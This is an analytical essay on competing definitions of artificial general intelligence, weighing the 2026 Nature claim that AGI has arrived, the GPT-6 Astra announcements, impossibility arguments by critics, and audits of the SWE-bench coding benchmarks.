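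The remaining defence of human-centred definitions is that AI affects people. A worker wants to know whether a machine can do her job, and a patient wants to know whether it is as reliable as his doctor. Comparing the machine with people is a direct way to find out. But people are also affected by machines that do things no person can, and a test of only human abilities would not measure those things. This defence therefore supports measuring how AI affects people, which only sometimes requires comparing AI with them.

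### What a human scale leaves out

AlphaFold, a DeepMind program, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. No item in the ten-domain score of Hendrycks and colleagues tests this. A low score for AlphaFold would be fair, because it does only one thing. But if two assistants had the same broad range of human skills and only one could also predict protein shapes, they would get the same score, even though the difference would matter to a drug company.

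Percentiles also don't show how far a system is above the best people, although that is the range where machines differ most from people and from one another. Most adults can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. A machine that could repeat 100 digits and one that could repeat a billion would both rank at the very top, because both would outperform everyone in the sample.

Requiring a system to match humans in every faculty can make an overall verdict misleading. One system might be slightly better than the median adult in all ten of DeepMind's faculties, while another outperforms every living person in nine but falls just short of the median in social cognition. A headline writer might well call the first AGI and the second "not yet human-level", even though the second would probably do far more to change science or warfare. The verdict would be correct under the definition,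 and would mislead only readers who took "not yet human-level" to mean "less capable than a human".

Examiners can easily fix some of this. If they publish the number of digits along with the percentile, readers can see the difference between 100 digits and a billion. They can also put abilities that have no human baseline in a separate list, outside the comparison with people. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) argues that researchers should question the assumptions that language models should take tests written for humans and that they must reason in ordinary language. A test that examined only written reasoning could miss the extra work that the glow-stick model does without words.

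Abilities that nobody has thought of are harder to test for. LeCun's side argues that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots, and test writers share these blind spots. They can add echolocation to a list of abilities because bats use it. But if no animal or machine has yet shown an ability, they may have to wait until a system does something unexpected and then work out what it was.

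## Judging the claim that AGI has already arrived

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis said at Davos that current AI systems were "nowhere near" AGI, according to Fortune (2026). The next month, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, in which Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that the best language models are already generally intelligent. Most of the objections concern parts of their argument other than the three tiers of evidence.

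### The argument in *Nature*

The argument has four steps:

1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. We know this from what they say and do, since we can't look inside their heads to check that they understand.
3. The best language models converse and solve problems across a similar range, often at a higher level than most people.
4. The same evidence should lead to the same conclusion, so these models have general intelligence too.

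Chen and colleagues informally define a general intelligence as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think clear cases are enough. For example, a human has general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at arithmetic. They set aside LeCun's view that even humans lack it as too far removed from most discussion of AI. Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, considers this the important step and isn't convinced that Turing would have taken it. The step is safe if "general" is used in its modest, everyday sense.

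Their lowest tier of evidence is the Turing test. According to Johnson, judges in a March 2025 study took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans. Judges who couldn't tell a machine from a person would pick it about half the time. The result shows how well GPT-4.5 imitates people in conversation, but not that it was more intelligent than those people.

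For the middle tier, Chen and colleagues point to olympiad medals and PhD-level problem solving. They add, correctly, that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. But the evidence comes from more than one system. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) mentions that an enhanced version of Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard in mathematics, whereas GPT-4.5 produced the Turing-test result. Strong results from different systems don't show that any one of them has general intelligence, so the argument needs a single model that achieves all of these results. Such a model is easier to find now than it was in early 2025.

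Chen and colleagues also answer several objections in advance:

- **World models.** Critics say that language models know which words go together but not how the world works. Chen and colleagues reply that a system has a world model as long as it can work out how things would go in situations other than the actual one. A model that can say what happens to a full glass bottle in a freezer has some of this ability.
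- **Embodiment.** They argue that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. They put the demand for a body down to anthropocentric bias.
- **Agency.** They concede that present models don't form goals of their own, and that even coding agents usually act only when a user gives them a task. But they think the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when somebody asks, would still be intelligent.

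The answer on world models is the weakest of these. Ali Hasan points out on Daily Nous that it conflicts with John Searle's Chinese Room argument, which the paper doesn't discuss. Searle imagined a man who doesn't understand Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook. The man could answer questions about bottles in freezers the same way, so anyone who agrees with Searle will deny that such answers show understanding.

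### Objections to the definition

Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, then call it anthropocentric to require a body. Humans can control movement, so a disembodied alien might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent in their sense. They could reply that movement isn't a cognitive task, although DeepMind includes producing actions among its ten faculties. If that reply is right, their definition never required a body, and they don't need to accuse anyone of bias. If it is wrong, they have to rely on the word "almost" in their definition to allow for a system that can't move. Either way, the charge of anthropocentrism is odd, because they take both their tasks and their standard from humans.

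Will Conner, another commenter, says he knows of no serious expert who requires a *human* body. He does find it plausible that a generally intelligent system has to receive feedback from its environment and adapt to it. Hawking is not a counterexample, since he had a body and acted on his own initiative. However, a language model with tools does get some feedback, for example when a program it has written crashes.

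Conner is also unsatisfied with the oracle because he thinks general intelligence may require a system to form new goals in new situations. A commenter on Leiter Reports argues similarly that in a truly open-ended situation nobody has specified the task, so the system has to work out what is worth doing. If a user picks the task instead, the general intelligence belongs to the user. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken this objection a little, because the games come without instructions and Astra worked out the aim of each one. But it played only because somebody started the game. Whether that matters depends on the definition of general intelligence, and the one in the 2007 book that introduced the term AGI to many researchers includes "autonomous self-control".

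In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard for AGI. They say that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that current systems lack persistent goals and depend on people to set up and check their work. The accusation is fair if the comparison is with the 2007 book. But AGI had no single original standard, since Gubrud's 1997 definition was about replacing people in industrial and military operations. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Legg and Hutter, whose measure sets no threshold for general intelligence.

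A more radical proposal defines intelligence by how a system arrives at its answers. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue that intelligence consists of attempting, failing and revising, and that the Turing test checks only whether a machine's outputs match a human's. They don't require a machine to use the same algorithm as a brain, and they also see this process in honeybee swarms choosing a nest. They find that current AI agents carry out parts of the process but none frames the problem it is solving. Someone who accepts this definition can accept every test result in the *Nature* article and still reject its conclusion.

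Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, thinks the definition in *Nature* fails because a large enough look-up table, like Block's imaginary machine, could handle any task that consists of typed questions and answers, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. This refutes the view that intelligence simply *is* the right behavior. But Chen and colleagues mostly treat behavior as evidence of intelligence, and no such table could exist. Even with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are $10^{300}$ possible messages of 100 words, compared with about $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Most of the messages would be nonsense, but the sensible ones would still outnumber the atoms. Maudlin answers that the table's size is irrelevant, and that language models prove an unintelligent system can give good answers without being bigger than the universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent,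 which is the point in dispute.

### Objections to the inference

Maudlin also argues that a system's origin is evidence about whether it is intelligent. A glance at an apple in a grocery shop is normally enough to tell you that it grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if you learned that a factory had been making very good imitations. Similarly, he says, good answers from an unaided person are evidence of intelligence, but the same answers from a system built to produce them may not be, and treating the two cases differently is not bias.

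He is right about the principle. Behavior is evidence of intelligence only if an unintelligent system would be less likely to produce it. A network trained on a vast amount of human conversation would probably chat like a person whether or not it was intelligent, so the 73 per cent result is much weaker evidence than the same result would be from an alien that had never read our books.

The point is weaker when a model solves new problems. If a model proves a theorem that nobody had proved, it can't have copied the proof, though it may have recombined known methods. Early in 2026, AI systems solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. This is only weak evidence that they did something new, because researchers quoted by a commenter on Leiter Reports thought it highly plausible that humans had already found the solutions years before. When asked, Maudlin said that no performance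 could persuade him on its own. This goes too far, because a system's origin is only indirect evidence about what happens inside it, and the right successes are evidence about that too.

In a letter also printed in *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes, when only people are. Engineers know that a language model works by statistically predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Vannacci thinks this explains the model's behavior well enough without intelligence, so a claim of AGI would need behavior that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

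It is hard to see how any computer program could meet that standard, since a program's mechanism always accounts for what it does. A complete neuroscience would also explain human behavior, but nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. "Predicting the next token" describes a network's task but not how the network performs it. Neel Nanda and colleagues knew that their small network could add, but they had to examine its internal workings to discover that it used trigonometry.

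Quattrociocchi and colleagues have better evidence that matching answers can come from different processes. In one study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, and their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often became less confident or withheld judgment, while the models tended to stay confident. This is a good reason to distrust a test that records only final answers. However, overconfidence is also behavior, and the researchers found it by observing the models more closely, so the study doesn't show that behavior is the wrong kind of evidence. The economic studies they cite, from 2023 to 2025, are too old to be much evidence about the models of late 2026.

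Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher who runs the blog, offers a counterexample to the claimed range of abilities. He says language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, because judges sometimes have political or practical reasons that they leave out of their written opinions. A reader replied that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. The reply seems right, since a brilliant student with the same reading list would make the same mistake. Still, deciding cases as judges do is a cognitive task that some humans can do, so failing at it counts against the models under the definition in *Nature*.

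### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

Greg Brockman ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in which Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Days earlier, Sam Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). If Altman is right that the term is so poorly defined, outsiders have no way to check what Brockman announced.

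Brockman said that people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, calls this a historical claim, and compares it with saying that the first smartphone began the smartphone era although it lacked many features of today's phones. That is a fair reading, but no test result could refute such a claim now, and Brockman may not have meant it to be checked. Bauschard calls Astra "proto-AGI" because the public evidence doesn't show that it outperforms people at most economically valuable work or has human-level intelligence across the full range of real life.

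According to Expansión, Jensen Huang offered no evidence of his own when he announced that AGI had arrived. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that he had made the claim before and had also said that AGI doesn't matter. In his post, he mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips behind Astra and called for 400,000 to come online. None of this makes his claim false, but his announcement is not evidence for it.

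Among the sceptics, Marcus (2026) accepted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model was probably a genuine advance. He felt vindicated that it builds symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had recommended for nearly a decade. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is outside tests, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against.

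People who define AGI differently would keep disagreeing about a system that met some of their definitions and not others, however capable it was. Their disagreement therefore doesn't prove that AGI hasn't arrived. Huxiu claims that it does, reasoning that the arguments would stop if a system had really reached AGI.

The test results also need careful reading. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that an early draft of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6 per cent, and the published version gave 99.9 per cent. Both figures match ARC Prize's own results for different reasoning settings, but choosing the best of several runs makes a model look better. Astra scored the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the combined index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and ranked lower than Sol on GDPval-AA, the firm's test of office tasks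 from 44 occupations.

Altman made bigger claims in the autumn. At a conference in Abu Dhabi, he said that AI had not been as smart as the best scientists in most cases at the start of the year but was now smarter. Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени* points out that he gave no specific evidence. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that in December he predicted OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe.

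One potentially important piece of evidence comes from thezvi's weekly newsletter. In late November, *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A newsletter is weak evidence for such a large claim. If mathematicians confirm the proof, it would be a good candidate for the top tier in *Nature*, revolutionary breakthroughs that few humans ever make, although a person shares the credit.

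### One model, nine verdicts

The table applies the main definitions to GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI released it in September 2026. "Undetermined" means the evidence described here doesn't settle the matter.

| Definition | What it requires | Evidence for Astra | Verdict | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Judges go wrong as often as they do with a person | The older GPT-4.5 seemed more human than people did | Undetermined | The same test with Astra |
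| Lower two tiers in *Nature* | Conversation, and expert performance in several fields | Earlier models already met both tiers, according to Chen and colleagues; Astra is stronger in mathematics | Met | Nothing, if you accept their reading of the evidence |
| Universal intelligence | A high score over all computable environments | Success in unfamiliar games | Undetermined | A reference machine, a sample of environments and a threshold |
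| Wang's definition | Adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources | Adapts within a task | Undetermined | A rule for how much adaptation is enough |
| Competent AGI | At least the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Strong in mathematics and programming | Undetermined | An agreed list of tasks with human baselines |
| Well-educated adult | Full marks in ten domains | Still invents facts; doesn't build up knowledge from task to task | Not met | Better long-term memory and fewer invented facts |
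| DeepMind's ten faculties | Above the median adult in every faculty | Strong reasoning; weak retention | Undetermined | A full profile against an adult sample |
| ARC Prize's definition | Acquiring any skill a human can, as efficiently | Beat the baseline on 96% of levels with one harness | Undetermined | Other kinds of skill, and a rule for what is enough |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Good results on samples of office work | Undetermined | Comparisons with workers across whole jobs |

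For some of the undetermined verdicts, the evidence favors one answer. Astra would very probably do well in Turing's game, since a much weaker model did. Astra probably falls short of the charter's definition, even if physical work doesn't count. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by OpenAI and Google, that AI handles much shorter tasks inside those companies than benchmarks suggest. More testing would not settle the verdicts for universal intelligence and Wang's definition until somebody sets a threshold.

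The same weakness counts differently under the two definitions based on mental abilities. Huxiu reports that Astra discards the notation it invents for one task and can't build on it in the next. That alone rules Astra out as AGI under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, who are reluctant to count outside notes as memory. Under DeepMind's definition, Astra probably falls below the median adult in learning, but a good system of notes might change that.

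The table also shows a problem with dating AGI to September 2026. Under the one definition that Astra clearly meets, AGI had already arrived by February. Brockman's claim holds only under a definition that Astra meets and GPT-5.6 Sol does not. The best candidate is one based on learning efficiency, because the two models differ so much on ARC-AGI-3. However, ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI.

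### Telling moved goalposts from a corrected test

When a model passes a test and critics ask for something more, the model's defenders often accuse them of moving the goalposts. This accusation is sometimes right, but critics are sometimes correcting a bad test. To judge which is happening, it helps to ask whether anyone stated the new requirement before the result came in, and whether ordinary people would meet it.

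ARC Prize does well on both questions. It warned in March 2026, when the best score was below 1 per cent, that a saturated score would not prove AGI, so it was not making excuses when it repeated the warning in September. People can also do most of what it says the games leave out, such as handling situations that have no fixed rules. The demand that a system keep what it learns also passes, because Hendrycks and colleagues stated it in 2025 and nearly everyone remembers some of what they learned the day before.

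Philosophers also described the look-up table objection to the Turing test long before any language model fooled a judge, so Maudlin did not make it up to avoid an unwelcome result.

The demand for revolutionary discoveries fails the second question, because almost no one makes any, yet we still consider people generally intelligent. It is a reasonable requirement for superintelligence. Chen and colleagues make the same objection to industry leaders who demand perfect reliability, which people also lack. A commenter on Leiter Reports suggests that a machine should have to match a person using the same energy and space. People would meet this requirement automatically, but few earlier definitions of AGI mention energy, so it looks like a different goal.

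Walsh's eight-year-old test is harder to classify. People would pass, since the task must be one that a child can do, but he hasn't said which task. If Astra could do 999 out of 1,000 such tasks, it would still fail his test, but the result would hardly show a lack of general intelligence. One possible task comes from Leiter Reports, where Gary Smith asked the models available at the time to draw a possum and label its body parts. They drew good possums but put labels in the wrong places, such as "ear" pointing to a foot. Someone should repeat this with Astra before using it as an objection. The fairest method would be to publish a list of tasks that children can do, then give it to both the model and some children.

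A new requirement can be legitimate even if nobody stated it beforehand. If a school discovers that exam questions leaked, it can make everyone sit another exam, whatever their marks. Similarly, a critic who learns that a model was trained on a test's questions can ask for a new test. The critic's reason must not depend on who passed, and the new test should apply to people as well.

If critics may not raise the standard for AGI after seeing a result, companies may not lower it either. OpenAI's 2018 charter set the standard as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. In September, the company could have tried to show that Astra meets that standard, but Brockman talked about an era and a spiritual concept instead.

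## Whether critics of AGI describe current research accurately

People who doubt that AI research is heading towards AGI usually base this partly on how AI systems are built and how well they perform. Both change quickly, so a description that was accurate when the critic wrote it can be wrong two years later. That doesn't always make the conclusion wrong. A reader can check such an argument in five steps:

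1. Write down the critic's conclusion, including words such as "never" or "at any scale".
2. List what the argument assumes about how AI systems are built or how they perform.
3. Date each assumption by its evidence, which may be much older than the article.
4. Compare each assumption with current work.
5. Correct whatever is out of date and see whether the conclusion still follows.

In *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy*, Velthoven and Marcus (2024) argue that AI doesn't formulate new scientific explanations, because it generalises from examples. (E.J. Marcus works on AI for cancer research and is not Gary Marcus.) The philosopher Karl Popper held that people instead invent theories and then try to refute them. Velthoven and Marcus mistakenly write that language models such as ChatGPT learn by filling in words that trainers have hidden in a sentence. Some older models did learn this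 way, but the models behind ChatGPT learned to predict the next token. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, because both methods teach a model from examples.

A more important correction is that developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem and gets a reward if the attempt passes a check. A model that proposes proofs until a proof-checking program accepts one is closer to Popper's process of guessing and refuting. Velthoven and Marcus could still reply that people choose the problems and write the checks, but that claim is narrower than their original one.

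### What the critic is against

Some critics say no machine could have general intelligence. Others say only that present methods won't produce it. Still others object to the concept, as in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*.

A better model is direct evidence against an earlier claim that present methods had reached their limit. It counts against the claim that AGI is impossible only if the argument for that claim implies that no machine could do what the model has just done. It hardly affects the objection that the term "AGI" is too vague, because it doesn't make the term clearer.

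*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts doubts about language models more finely. A sceptic may believe that no computer could produce human-level language, that a computer would take too long to do so, that a model can't learn to do it from a feasible amount of data, that the model's design can't represent what is needed, or that producing language isn't computation at all. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of arguments are really about learning. For example, LeCun has argued that language models lack a model of the world. A large enough network could probably represent one, so the dispute is about whether it can learn one from text. Experiments can test that, but it is hard to think of one that would show that producing language isn't computation.

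Critics' conclusions can also be broader than their premises allow. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, argues that AGI cannot emerge from current neural networks "regardless of scale", partly because they are static and can't restructure themselves. This is still largely true of the models companies sell, whose parameters don't change as people use them. It is a good reason to doubt that a bigger frozen network would start to retain what it learns, but it doesn't rule out training the same kind of network while people use it, or adding a memory.

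Critics also need to say whose research they mean. The large laboratories train huge neural networks on large amounts of data, but many of the researchers who used the term AGI earlier take other approaches. Wang's system, NARS, reasons with uncertain beliefs and revises them under time pressure. Goertzel's Hyperon project combines neural networks with logic and other methods, and Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University builds systems that learn models of cause and effect. An argument that language models can't become AGI doesn't apply to these three programmes, and Goertzel himself doubts that language models alone will lead to AGI. Likewise, GPT-6 Astra's results are not evidence that NARS works.

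### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) take the most extreme position, that AGI is mathematically impossible. Their October 2026 essay, *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defends a book they first published in 2022. They argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are complex systems, which behave in a "non-ergodic" way. They say machine learning is reliable only if the cases a program meets later come from the same distribution as its training examples. They conclude that no machine can learn to be generally intelligent, because this condition isn't met in a non-ergodic world.

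A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. These average 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player has about as many bad rounds as good ones. One of each multiplies the player's money by 0.9, which is equivalent to multiplying it by about 0.949 each round, a loss of about 5 per cent.

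If everyone starts with $100, the four equally likely results after two rounds are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, a few enormous winners raise the expected average to over $13,000, while a player with 50 good rounds and 50 bad ones has about 52 cents.

The gamble shows that averages can mislead, but a machine could still learn how it works. A program that watched a few hundred rounds could work out the two multipliers and their odds, then correctly predict that most players will lose nearly everything. It could do this even though the players' wealth is non-ergodic, because the multipliers and odds stay the same. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the example is much simpler than real complex systems, which they think lack recurrent patterns. If so, the lack of patterns would prevent a machine from learning those systems,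 but non-ergodicity alone does not imply that such patterns are missing.

Much of human life has patterns. Sentences follow grammar, shops open in the morning, and dropped glasses break. Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models are workable partial models of mostly correct syntax. They would therefore have to show that general intelligence depends on parts of life with no pattern that a machine could learn, but they assert this in the essay more than they argue for it.

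### How language models learn

Landgrebe and Smith call supervised learning "the tool that generates all LLMs" (large language models). In supervised learning, each training example comes with the right answer, and the program adjusts itself to reduce its average error. This reasonably describes a language model's initial training, where the right answer is the next token of an existing text, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, which was no longer new when they wrote. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, R1-Zero, which it had given mathematics and programming problems after the initial training. DeepSeek rewarded correct results without first training the model on worked solutions. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

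In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, which change as it improves. The essay's formula for the average error on a fixed set of examples therefore doesn't describe this stage of training. But this correction doesn't refute the argument, because a model that has practised on competition problems may still fail at something very different. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that any system that learns from experience needs the future to resemble the past in some way.

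Put like that, the argument applies to people too. A child also learns from a limited sample of the past in a changing world, so if this ruled out general intelligence, people would not have it. Landgrebe and Smith say that people are different because the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". That is hard to believe, because even a driver who meets her first moose on a road has years of experience with brakes, animals and moving objects. And if a brain can cope with a non-ergodic world, such a world does not prevent intelligence in general, so Landgrebe and Smith need another reason why a machine can't cope with it.

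Landgrebe and Smith also argue that nobody could obtain an adequate mathematical model of a brain. Some people argue that a computer could be intelligent because a suitable one could simulate any physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the simulation would need the right equations and the starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, along with the brain's surroundings. They are right that being able to simulate a brain in principle gives engineers no practical way to do it. They are also right about the universal approximation theorem, which establishes that a big enough neural network can come as close as you like to any continuous function on a bounded domain, but not that training will find that network.

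Developers don't have to simulate a brain. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without any model of his neurons. Landgrebe and Smith argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce a single history and couldn't predict an open environment, but the original brain couldn't predict it either. If the copy handled surprises as well as the original, it would be strange to call only the original intelligent.

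### What the SWE-bench audits found

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that benchmark scores don't show general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. The model is given the code and a description of the bug, and it succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these problems that software engineers had checked. Developers quoted scores on it for a year and a half, until OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported two flaws in the benchmark, one that raises scores and one that lowers them.

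One fault is that some of the tests reject correct repairs, which makes models look worse than they are. For instance, some require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that an older model, o3, did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 82. That is 59.4 per cent of the problems reviewed and about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, though people sometimes quote the 59 per cent as if it applied to all 500 problems.

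The other fault is contamination, meaning that a model saw test questions or answers in training. OpenAI tested one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or repairs from memory. Given only a problem's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of the description and the repair. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a setting that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the software's release history.

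Landgrebe and Smith mention both faults but conclude that the benchmark "overstated capability". The audit doesn't show that this was the net effect. The 31 suspicious successes are 6 per cent of the benchmark, and contamination may have helped the models solve other problems, but unfair tests may have rejected some correct solutions.

Landgrebe and Smith then cite a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it when it came out in 2025, compared with over 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. They fairly point out that its tasks are also longer and harder. But the score was a year old by the time they used it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that scores on the public part of the benchmark rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. Landgrebe and Smith also say SWE-bench Pro is built from private commercial code, although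 the score they quote matches the one for the public part.

The new score has problems too. In the same audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, five months after recommending it as the replacement. If that share applies to the public part, a model that scored 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, perhaps because some tests are too lax. Even if it passed all the broken tasks and none of those passes were valid, it would still have passed about 50 of the 70 sound tasks in every 100, more than twice the original score.

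Contamination could explain some of the improvement. In February, OpenAI found a few cases of it in SWE-bench Pro, though they were rarer and milder than in the older benchmark, and no model could produce a complete fix from memory. The Center for AI Safety reproduced OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4 with its own setup in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. This is good evidence that OpenAI reported those results correctly, but it can't rule out contamination, since a model that has memorised an answer can produce it in either setup.

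Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible, so the outdated score doesn't undermine their main conclusion. But they also predict that tests with hidden and continually renewed material will show that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this is already false. Almost any long prompt is a sequence that has never occurred before, and the small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied learned to add pairs of numbers it had never seen.

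Landgrebe and Smith may have meant new kinds of situation. ARC-AGI-3 is a fairly good test of that, since its games are private and come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on it with the Standard harness five weeks before the date of the essay, which doesn't mention the result. Landgrebe and Smith could object, as ARC Prize itself does, that the games have fixed rules, but they would then need to say which result would count against their view.

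Their evidence on other benchmarks is harder to check because some of the references are wrong. The reference for distortions in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, leads to a paper called *Protecting human cognition in the age of AI*, and the one for MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, leads to a paper on numeric planning.

### A proof that learning to be human-like takes too long

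van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have a mathematical proof that nobody can create human-like or human-level AI by machine learning in any practical amount of time. A theorem doesn't go out of date, so the thing to check is whether it is about AI research at all.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect examples of situations paired with what people do in them. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, below a given size, that chooses a human-like behavior slightly more often than chance would. They argue that even this is intractable, meaning that the time and data required grow astronomically as the situations get more complex.

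The proof relies on a puzzle that another researcher, Shuichi Hirahara, had shown to be intractable. You receive strings of zeros and ones, each with a label of 0 or 1. You also know that one of two things is true: either some small program predicts every label perfectly, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. You have to find out which. The argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method.
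2. Give it the strings and labels from the puzzle as if they were situations and behaviors.
3. Test the resulting program on new strings. If it beats chance, the perfect program exists, and if it doesn't, there is no such program.
4. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so Ingenia can't have a fast learning method.

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the flaw is in step 2. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behavior, but the strings in the puzzle can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, so the method could work on human behavior and still fail on some of those strings. The proof shows that no method can quickly learn every such pattern, which computer scientists already knew, but it doesn't show that human behavior is one of the hard patterns.

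Guerzhoy demonstrates the problem by replacing human behavior in the proof with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The same reasoning would then show that no program can learn to classify those photographs, though programs have done so since 2012. It would also show that no program can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

To repair the proof, somebody would have to describe human behavior mathematically and show that it contains patterns no program can learn. Messages that people encrypt with a secret random key are an easy but unhelpful example. No program could learn to predict the encrypted text without the key, but people couldn't either, so a program's failure to predict it wouldn't be evidence that the program lacks general intelligence.

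The proof would also not apply to many definitions of AGI, even if it were sound. Ingenia's program has to do what people might do in the same situation, so a system that found a better chess move than any human would play could count as a failure. The theorem is therefore more relevant to Turing's imitation game than to definitions based on how well a system performs.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behavior is practical. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable, though that point doesn't require a theorem. They go much further when they say that all AI systems will be wrong in "exponentially many situations", and that anyone who thinks an AI is very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. If every success only shows that the test was too easy, no result could count against their view. They could avoid this problem by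 specifying a hard test in advance.

Guerzhoy points out that a physical process on Earth did produce beings with human-level language. If no physical process could do this in a practical amount of time, our existence would be almost unbelievably lucky. This is a strong reply to the claim that human-level language is intractable in general. It is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues' argument, because human evolution didn't work from a collection of examples of human behavior.

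In 2026 van Rooij and Guest warned psychologists against substituting AI systems for human thinking in research, according to a press release from Radboud University. That advice doesn't depend on the disputed proof. Centaur supports it better than the proof does, because the model matched people's choices without giving much reason to think it worked like a mind.

### Predictions with dates

LeCun's criticism of language models is easier to test because he has given examples. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table, which moves the object too. He believed that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn it.

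Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. Hendrycks and colleagues later scored GPT-5 at 9 out of 10 for general knowledge, using questions that include what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. LeCun's premise about text was wrong, since a model can apparently work out much of everyday physics from indirect descriptions. His description of the models is also outdated, because developers now train many of them on images as well as text.

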